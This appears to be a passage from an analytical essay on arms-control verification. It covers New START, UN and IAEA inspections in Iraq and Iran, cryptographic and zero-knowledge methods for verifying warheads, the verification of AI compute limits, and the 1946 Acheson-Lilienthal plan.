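New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300. Satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, so the inspections gave both governments evidence they could not easily get elsewhere.

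The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to inspectors and said Western travel restrictions were keeping Russian inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian long-range bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such sites.

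This is almost exactly the fear behind the transparency-security trade-off. But Putin made the argument in public, during a war in which he wanted to pressure Washington. Russia also had an older complaint. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, says that Moscow disputed how the United States had converted about a hundred launchers and bombers and then stopped counting them. Suspending the treaty also let Russia punish the United States for supporting Ukraine while giving up little itself. The evidence does not show how much each motive contributed.

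Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to do so for another year after the treaty expired. Trump called it a "bad deal", and his under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. American officials wanted China included. Russia replied that Britain and France would then have to join too.

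New START expired on 5 February 2026. That week, negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed that new talks should begin quickly and that the US and Russian militaries should resume regular contact (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But after the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

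On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits or steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. That may mean China is slightly more willing to negotiate, or he may have left the condition out because the speech was short.

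The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, and both run crisis centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests extending these arrangements to China. A more ambitious suggestion is for all three countries to voluntarily respect the old limit of 700 missiles and bombers. China could probably accept this because its force is still below that number. But without verification the promise could become unstable, because each government would have to guess whether the others were keeping it.

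### What separated the successes from the failures

The amount of access requested does not explain which negotiations succeeded. The Soviet Union refused seven visits a year to the sites of seismic events, but later accepted far more visits to its missile bases. The United States accepted inspectors at its own missile bases, then rejected less intrusive visits to biological laboratories.

What a government expected to learn in return better explains whether it accepted inspection. At a missile base, each side gave up some secrecy and got a count of weapons it feared and could not otherwise check. The two forces were similar, so the exchange was roughly equal. In biology, the United States had the largest biodefence programme to expose and thought inspectors would learn little about a country that was cheating. The test-ban talks fall between these cases, because Washington would have learned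 something valuable from visits but Khrushchev thought his country had little to gain from them.

Under successful systems, the host also knew where inspectors could go or how much they could see. Negotiators could set such limits for missiles because an inspector who knows the right building can recognise a missile inside it. The limits are much less useful for a pathogen, which a cheat can move to an unlisted laboratory. The missile treaties therefore weaken the claim that armed forces will never admit inspectors, but do little to weaken Altmann's more specific worry about small, dual-use technologies.

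Four negotiations are too few to isolate one cause. In 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader, a weak economy and better verification technology than in 1963, and any of these may have mattered more than the design of the treaty. Politics also decided how long the inspections lasted. New START gave American inspectors a legal right to visit Russian bases, but when Russia refused inspections in 2022, nobody could force it to accept them.

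## What happened when inspection was imposed on a state?

In 1991 the United Nations Security Council made Iraq open its weapons plants to inspectors. An American-led coalition had just driven Iraq out of Kuwait, which it had invaded the year before, and the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. From then until 2003, UN inspectors had a legal right to enter almost any building in the country, backed by economic sanctions and American air power. This is the closest any international body has come to inspecting a state as a world authority would.

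### The inspectors' powers in Iraq

In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. Iraq had to declare what it owned, but the inspectors could also pick undeclared sites to inspect. The Council barred other countries from buying Iraqi oil until Iraq had disarmed.

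When Iraq resisted, the Council usually restated or extended these powers:

| Resolution | Date | What the Council demanded or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 687 | April 1991 | Disarmament under inspection, at declared sites and at others the inspectors choose |
| 707 | August 1991 | Immediate access to all places, records and vehicles, and inspection flights anywhere |
| 715 | October 1991 | Long-term monitoring of factories and laboratories that could resume the work |
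| 1154 | March 1998 | Access to presidential sites under special rules, with a warning of the "severest consequences" |
| 1284 | December 1999 | A new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, in place of UNSCOM |
| 1441 | November 2002 | A "final opportunity", with access to everything, including palaces, and private interviews |

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

Iraq tested these rights early. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of uranium-enrichment equipment. In September another team found papers on a nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad office building. When the team refused to hand them back, Iraqi guards kept it in the car park for four days before letting it leave with the papers.

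By the end of 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. The IAEA had removed Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material by early 1994. Iraq also destroyed many weapons on its own in the summer of 1991, secretly and without proper records, because it wanted to hide how much it had owned. Years later it could not prove that those weapons were gone.

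Iraq's biological programme took longest to expose. Inspectors traced imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which microbes multiply, that were far too large for the country's hospitals, and Iraq then admitted having produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected a month later, in 1995, following a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of most of the programme to the luck of this defection, which gives the inspectors too little credit. In four years, with the strongest inspection rights ever granted and in a country that had just lost a war, the inspectors had uncovered the production but not the weapons.

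### Palaces and spies

In 1996 UNSCOM agreed to send only a few inspectors at first into sites that Iraq called sensitive for its national security. Iraq later declared its presidential sites off limits altogether. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated a compromise under which senior diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight of these sites. The inspectors visited them that spring, but by the end of October Iraq had stopped co-operating with UNSCOM. In December UNSCOM's inspectors left for good, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

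UNSCOM had no satellites or spies of its own, so it depended on governments for information, aircraft and many of its experts. This allowed governments to use inspections for their own purposes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to co-ordinate with people plotting a coup. The targets in December 1998 included organisations that guarded Saddam. That does not prove that inspectors had supplied the locations, but Iraqi officials deciding whether to open a palace to them would probably have acted on suspicion alone.

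### Why did Iraq obstruct inspectors after it had stopped?

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, which helped bring on the war that destroyed the regime.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam feared for his own survival. The United States was covertly helping his opponents, and he had already faced uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. Inspectors also needed to question the staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing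 the weapons programmes, but the same office ran Saddam's personal security. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to these kinds of sites.

That pattern alone does not reveal the motive, because an office that hid weapons and guarded the president would have blocked inspectors for either reason. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence, because in them he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly missed this motive. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, their intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not trouble them much, because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things.

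American investigators concluded after the war that Saddam obstructed inspections because he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman call this a misreading, but a ruler can both hide his bodyguards' routines and welcome his neighbours' doubts. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did prove it, at modest cost. But the group did so after an army had occupied the country and removed the government, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam ruled.

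Iraq also had little to gain from complying. Resolution 687 offered an end to the oil embargo in return for disarmament, but in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. The United States could veto the lifting of the embargo, so a government that wanted Saddam gone could withhold the reward the Council had promised. This explanation fits well with the fear of a coup and probably matters as much.

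### The return of the inspectors in 2002

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, as American troops gathered in the Gulf. The new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, a change meant to keep spies out. Within about a week its inspectors had entered a presidential palace. They visited more than 400 sites, found no stockpiles, and supervised the destruction of some 70 missiles of a type that had exceeded the permitted range in tests. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said he needed months to finish. The United States and Britain invaded that month, without a new authorisation from the Security Council.

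Iraq opened its palaces to inspectors in the last four months before the war, and was invaded anyway. This complicates part of Coe and Vaynman's argument, which is that without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and there would have been no war. They could answer that Iraq co-operated late and grudgingly, and that Washington needed inspections it could count on to be permanent. Even so, the episode suggests that Saddam had reason to doubt whether openness would save him. It also shows that a credible threat of invasion could win access that seven years of sanctions and argument had not.

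### Iran's military sites

Iraq and Iran both joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspection under it. The Security Council imposed far wider inspections on Iraq in 1991, whereas in Iran the agency has worked mainly under agreements that the government accepted. The basic agreement, in force since 1974, concerns nuclear material, and Iran has long maintained that the agreement does not open ordinary military bases to foreigners.

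The best-known quarrel was over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Inspectors saw parts of it in 2005 and found nothing unusual. In 2012 they asked to examine a building where they suspected that Iran had carried out explosives tests useful for a nuclear weapon. Iran refused, and satellite images then showed workers demolishing structures and moving earth. Iran allowed sampling in 2015, but its own technicians took the samples while the agency monitored them. The agency concluded that the earlier work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

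The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers set deadlines for resolving disputes over inspections. If Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency could not agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, a commission had 7 days to decide by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes. Iran had therefore agreed to open any site these members insisted on, including military ones, though its leaders kept saying publicly that military sites were closed. The commission never had to use this procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, and in February 2021 Iran ended the wider access it had been granting to undeclared sites.

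### The strikes of June 2025

By then the agency was investigating uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 its 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran's failure to explain the traces broke the inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was due for its first inspection on the day the bombing started. Nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant or knows exactly where it is.

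Iran's parliament responded with a law that suspended co-operation and let the Supreme National Security Council decide on every inspection (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Confirms Deal for Access to Iranian Facilities*). In September 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution against it. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspection would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations", a direct appeal to military necessity. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again.

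### What the agency could see in late 2026

The agency's report of 13 November 2026, in a Persian version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, lists the Bushehr nuclear power plant as the only facility inspectors had been able to visit in the preceding months. Before June 2025, they were in Iranian facilities almost every day (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*).

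The greatest worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this stock before the attacks and estimated the rest. It no longer knows where the material is or whether it is intact. It cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some to weapons, though it does not claim that this has happened. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that had tracked what they produced.

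Iran's decisions about where to admit inspectors follow the value of the information they could gather more closely than the state of the buildings. Of Iran's 22 declared facilities, 13 escaped the strikes of June 2025. Three of those are units at Bushehr. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, the agency had received no access to the other ten. Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, although an attack that spring had hit a structure 350 metres from the reactor. Inspections there reveal little, because the power station's location and purpose are already well known. Iran's choices do not show its motive, since a government would choose the same way whether it was hiding uranium to protect it from bombing or to build a weapon.

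At the Board's November meeting, the four Western powers repeated that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (PressTV, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reported that a deputy foreign minister said the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met.

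### Did inspection help the attackers?

One of Iran's two charges is espionage. After the United States offered 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the reward might tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering", and Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information. The reward is a real temptation, but there is little evidence that inspectors helped direct the bombing. The attackers did not need an inspector to find the plants at Natanz and Fordow, because an Iranian opposition group had exposed the first in 2002 and Western leaders had announced the second in 2009.

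The other charge is that the United States and Israel used the agency's legal authority as cover. The Business Times notes that military action followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months. Israel cannot have planned a campaign of that size overnight, so the Board's vote of 12 June did not cause it, though the vote may well have made the attack easier to justify. Even honest inspection carries this risk, and confidentiality rules cannot remove it, because the harmful information is the published verdict.

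The stockpile is a harder case than either, because an inspector who confirms where the uranium is necessarily identifies a target. One solution is to dilute the uranium so that its location matters much less. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that foresaw doing this inside Iran under the agency's supervision. Three weeks later, President Trump declared the memorandum over.

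### Selective enforcement

In both Iraq and Iran, the inspected state's enemies enforced the inspections. The United States decided whether the sanctions on Iraq would end, and it bombed Iraq in 1998 and invaded it in 2003. It bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, and was one of the four sponsors of the resolution that reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. The Board passed the resolution by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against (Al-Monitor (2026)).

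Under the IAEA's statute, the Board must report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. According to a statement published by the UK government (2026), the Board put this off in June 2025 to give Iran more time. By the time it reported, the United States and Israel had already attacked Iran twice. The IAEA's member states have declared that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, but the United States can veto any Security Council measure against itself and has often used its veto to protect Israel.

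Complaints of unequal treatment predate these strikes. In Resolution 687 the Council described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years earlier, in Resolution 487, it had called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. Israel has not done so, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on it for failing to comply. The five permanent members have never faced compulsory inspection of their nuclear arsenals either.

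Defenders of the Council can reasonably point out that Iraq had invaded two neighbours and used poison gas, and that Iran had promised in a treaty not to build nuclear weapons, which Israel never did. Enforcing the rules against only some states still prevents some violations. Unequal enforcement did not make the inspectors' findings wrong, and disarming Iraq was worth doing even though nobody disarmed its neighbours. But it does damage legitimacy, which in Weber's sense rests on belief. Governments that see only the Council's opponents inspected will learn to avoid inspection or to seek protection from a state with a veto.

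### Would an impartial authority have changed the incentives?

A world authority would probably have changed the most for Iran, whose strongest argument against inspection is that it exposes the country to attack. Grossi has offered to take Iran's legitimate security concerns into account, but he cannot promise that nobody will bomb a site after his inspectors leave. However impartial the inspectors are, that promise would have to come from an authority able to stop the United States and Israel as well as Iran. This is why a monopoly of force matters here, and so does the Security Council veto, which the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have abolished for nuclear violations. If Iran still kept inspectors out under such protection, it would be much harder to believe that fear of attack was its only reason.

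Iraq is less encouraging. From 1991 to 1995 it was hiding weapons, and it would have lied to neutral inspectors too. Saddam wanted those weapons partly because of Iran, so an authority would have had to protect him from Iran before he could safely give them up. After 1996, he would have had one less good reason to close his palaces to inspectors if they had no interest in a coup. But the authority that Altmann proposed would also apply international criminal law inside states, and Saddam had gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians. A fair court would have been more dangerous to him than a biased inspectorate, so he would have had strong reason to keep the authority's officers away.

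## Can verification be designed to reveal less?

An inspector who wants to know whether a container holds a nuclear warhead needs only a yes or no answer, but an ordinary measurement of the warhead's radiation would also reveal its design. If engineers can build a test that gives the answer without revealing the design, armed forces lose one of their best reasons to refuse inspection, and the case for a world authority becomes weaker.

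Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that hosts need "demonstrable control" over what inspectors collect, meaning that hosts can limit the information and check that inspectors respect the limit. Under managed access, hosts try to do this by hand, with covers and closed doors. But no device can help when the fact that proves compliance is itself the secret, such as the location of a military base.

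### A warhead behind a yes-or-no answer

An information barrier is a measuring device that processes secret data internally and displays only a verdict:

1. The host places a sealed container in front of a radiation detector.
2. The detector sends its readings to a processor inside a closed housing, where nobody can see them.
3. The processor compares the readings with a threshold that both sides have agreed on.
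4. A display shows whether the object passed.

Britain and Norway began developing such a device together in 2007. According to NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, they wanted it to be simple and fairly cheap. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*, a report by the two countries, explains that the device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed value. Plutonium for weapons contains little plutonium-240. The partners first tried two prototypes in the field in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. Norway played the country with nuclear weapons in that exercise, and Britain played a country without them (UK government, 2010).

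A high ratio does not prove that the container holds a warhead, since a lump of suitable plutonium would also pass. Inspectors therefore have to combine the barrier with other checks, such as following each container from the missile to the dismantlement plant.

Both sides also have reasons to distrust the box. The host might rig it to approve everything, and the inspectors might hide a recorder inside. Designing it together helps, but Norway has no warhead secrets to protect. Britain and the United States do, and they test verification methods with each other. The US Department of Energy (2017) notes that a 1958 agreement already lets the two countries exchange such secrets, so a leak during a test would do no harm. The programme is therefore useful for finding technical faults, but it reveals little about whether rivals would trust the result. But Russia, the United States and the IAEA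 worked together on an information barrier between 1996 and 2002, which suggests that rivals can at least share the engineering.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed one for verifying warheads. It compares each warhead with a reference warhead that inspectors believe is genuine, for example because they chose it from a missile in service.

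The method works like laying a photograph over its own negative, which leaves an even grey. The host, working alone, prepares a "negative" of the neutron image that a genuine warhead would produce and stores it in the detectors. Suppose each detector should end with a count of 1,200, and a genuine warhead would add 700 at one position. The host preloads that detector with 500, so a genuine warhead brings it to 1,200, the same count an empty detector would reach with nothing blocking the neutrons. If every detector ends near 1,200, the inspector learns that the warhead matches the reference but nothing about its shape. A fake that let through 800 at that position would bring the count to 1,300.

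A cheating host might prepare a false negative to match a false warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead. Suppose there is one genuine reference and nine fakes, and the host prepares one genuine negative and nine false ones. The fakes are certain to pass only if the inspector happens to pair the genuine negative with the reference, which has a probability of 1/10. With any other pairing something will not match, and if the measurement misses a mismatch one time in ten, the host escapes with a probability of:

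1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 0.19

A second, independent round would reduce this to 0.19², or about 4 per cent.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version at Princeton. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck. The tubes had no electronics for either side to tamper with. Aluminium and steel cubes under a cover stood in for the warhead.

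An arrangement identical to the reference produced only random variation. The team then reversed the arrangement, added a steel cube, or removed one, and the detectors showed each change beyond reasonable doubt. The result was weaker when the team replaced one steel cube with aluminium. A genuine object would produce a mismatch that large about 13 times in 1,000. Inspectors who rejected only results rarer than 1 in 100 would have accepted the fake. A stricter rule of 1 in 20 would have caught it, but would also have rejected about five of every hundred genuine warheads on the first test. Repeating the test can reduce both kinds of error.

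The experiment used no nuclear material. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a related method that uses slower neutrons, which are sensitive to particular isotopes, but that method had worked only in computer simulations. Secrecy also depends on the host following the procedure, because any mismatch leaves a partial image in the detectors. Philippe and colleagues see this as a deterrent to cheating, but an honest host that prepared a negative badly could also leak information.

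### Sealing a list of sites

These methods work only once a warhead is in front of an inspector, so a state must first list where its warheads are. That list is dangerous if negotiations collapse. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a way for a state to commit to the complete list at the start and disclose it gradually.

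Their design uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Anyone with the text can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly work back to the text or find another text that gives the same string. Applied to North Korea, the escrow would work as follows:

1. North Korea lays a grid of 151,200 points over its map. Perhaps 100 to 200 of them have sites it must declare.
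2. It writes a record for every point, including the empty ones, and hashes each record. A secret random number in each record stops others from guessing the contents and checking the guess.
3. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on. After 18 rounds one string remains, which it gives to the United States.
4. To disclose a site, it hands over that record and the 18 neighbouring hashes on the path to the final string. If the Americans can recompute the string, the record was in the original declaration. They learn nothing about any other point.
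5. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the record.

North Korea could not change the list undetected after seeing where inspectors went. If it had declared 150 sites and lied about 15 of them, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 15. However, North Korea might insist on choosing the order of visits and begin with sites that everyone already knew about.

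North Korea might also have left a site out. If the Americans suspected a location, they could name its coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove what its record for that point contained. If the record was empty, a special inspection would follow. This would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start. But proving that a site is on the list would also confirm a target for the Americans, so the two governments would probably have to limit how many locations the Americans could ask about.

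The escrow delays the disclosure of locations but can't prevent it. If talks failed halfway, the United States would still know half the list. That is much better for North Korea than revealing the whole list on the first day, and it might be enough to get talks started. Philippe and colleagues report no trial with governments. They also warn that hash functions can become insecure over time, and suggest combining several so that each side trusts at least one.

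Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, extend the idea to a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a warhead moves, its owner adds a sealed entry and a mathematical proof that the move obeyed the treaty, without revealing where the warhead went. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The proof covers only what the database records, so it would be worthless if someone had entered a false location. Perry and Zhukov reply that keeping a second, false database would be risky, because a country that loses track of its warheads makes them easier to steal. This argument is sensible, but inspectors would still have to compare some entries with real warheads.

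### What chips, power and hardware records could prove

Developers train an advanced AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how states could check compliance with limits on such training. An inspector has to establish that the declared work is what its owner claims and that nobody is doing large-scale work in secret.

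Counting a site's chips sets an upper limit on how much computing it can do. Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, needs 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to reach that threshold. One with 100,000 such chips needs about 29 days. The count does not show whether the chips trained one large model or answered millions of customers' questions.

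A power meter shows that a site is busy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as usable now for coarse detection, but notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes a perfect meter and an operator who is trying to hide work. It finds that the readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computing the operator could hide, because the energy needed for an operation varies. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can also rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it should have used.

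An inspector could verify more if each chip logged what it ran and signed the log with a secret key, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. The inspector could then check whether the logs from all the chips add up to the declared work. The method is only as reliable as the chip, and a government may not trust a chip that its rival designed. Some current chips already count their operations, but engineers built those counters to find faults and did not protect them from tampering by the chip's owner.

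| Method | What it could show | What else it might disclose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most a site could compute | The size and location of a country's computing reserves | Inspectors could adapt methods from nuclear treaties |
| Power readings | That a large site is busy | Outages and the rhythm of work | Usable now, but only roughly |
| Signed hardware records | Which programs ran, and for how long | Models and methods, unless the system hides them | Needs research |
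| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Models and data, unless the system hides them | Not yet proven |
| Running declared work again | Whether the declared work really took place | Code and data, unless both sides secure the computer | Has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Other secrets that staff know | Available now, with uncertain results |

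Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that counters a chip's owner cannot falsify would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Governments that started today would therefore wait five and a half to eight years. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful in the long run, having found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

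Recent designs are consistent with both judgements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a gateway that would record a data centre's traffic for later checking. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work needed to prove that a model produced a given answer. In exchange, the proof reveals some information about the model, which a military operator might find unacceptable.

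Armed forces would have particular reason to worry, because one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and weapons programmes. Daley lists what a monitor might learn, including which sites do national-security work and how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency. Baker, in the 2023 study of nuclear verification, was less worried about revealing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But they did so under treaties that each thought worth the risk, and a government that expects AI to give it a decisive lead may not think a treaty is worth it.

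### Better analysis extracts more secrets

Daley accepts that technology can make monitoring less intrusive, but objects that it also makes the same data more revealing. Even a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases to estimate when the laboratory's next model will be ready. A government also has to consider what its rival might learn from the stored data in ten years, with better AI.

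He describes a feedback loop in which fear of such inferences leads a state to release less data, so its rival is less sure of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, and the demand increases the state's fear. A better monitoring system can therefore make agreement harder.

Daley's remedy is "filterability": the monitoring system must be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check that it does. The parties would specify in advance what each channel can reveal. They would also test what someone could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the records. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a state's intelligence services.

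The objection is strongest against detailed data such as continuous power readings, in which a future analyst may find patterns that nobody can see today. It is weaker against an information barrier, which might give only one yes-or-no answer a month. No later advance in AI can recover readings that the device never released. Filterability is therefore a reason to prefer methods that discard the secret at the point of measurement over promises to guard it afterwards. But these methods cannot stop a rival from spying by other means, and if a treaty required states to announce large training runs, rivals would learn when the runs took place however well the devices worked.

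### Limits that these methods could rescue

The best candidates for verification that reveals less are limits on objects that inspectors can find and count, but whose design is secret. Warheads awaiting dismantlement qualify, and large AI training runs might once the hardware exists. For such limits, Altmann's premise looks too pessimistic, since a host could prove a great deal without opening the warhead or showing the model. Military AI is a less certain case because Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they note that small systems may be enough for narrow military tasks.

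In biodefence, an information barrier might one day confirm that a freezer contains anthrax without revealing the strain. But whether the anthrax is lawful depends on why it is held, which no sensor can measure.

Limits on ideas are even harder to verify. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how states could verify a ban on research into more capable AI. He cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two well-known language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Some ideas can be proven only in large experiments, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing, and inspectors at known data centres could check training code for forbidden methods. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms but regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.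 He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find them. But if AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will have fewer employees who might report it.

Privacy-preserving devices do not help with hidden laboratories, because an inspector has to find the laboratory before installing a device there. A world authority would have the same problem. Its officers would still depend on tips, even if they had wider powers of search and states had less to hide.

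## What world authorities over weapons have been planned in detail?

Since 1946, governments and scholars have designed several world authorities to control some or all of states' weapons. Some would have owned the mines and factories that a weapon depends on, with hardly any soldiers to guard them. Others would have commanded an army stronger than any state's. None was ever created, though the American government officially proposed one in 1946 and another in 1961.

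### Why five consultants gave up on inspection

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had publicly committed to seeking international control of atomic energy. The State Department asked five consultants to work out how this might be done. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, was their chairman. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, another member, had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The consultants answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so historians call their plan the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

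Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that there was no prospect of security in a system where states promised not to make bombs and inspectors visited their atomic plants to check. Most people at the time had this system in mind, and the five men had started with it seven weeks earlier.

Their main reason was that making reactor fuel and making bomb material are largely the same work. An inspector in a national enrichment plant would see lawful equipment in lawful use, and would have to judge what the government meant to do with the product. To have any chance of succeeding, inspectors would need to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon and know as much as the operators, who might be hiding their latest discoveries. A single large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have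 to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked.

Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would want to work as inspectors, and called the motive for doing so "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected endless quarrels over bribed, threatened or obstructed inspectors. They thought that as long as states ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of secret work and so have a reason to start some itself.

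The consultants proposed barring states from mining uranium or running enrichment plants. Any national mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever it was for, and an inspector who found one would not have to establish anybody's intentions. Biodefence laboratories are so hard to inspect because inspectors there do have to establish intentions.

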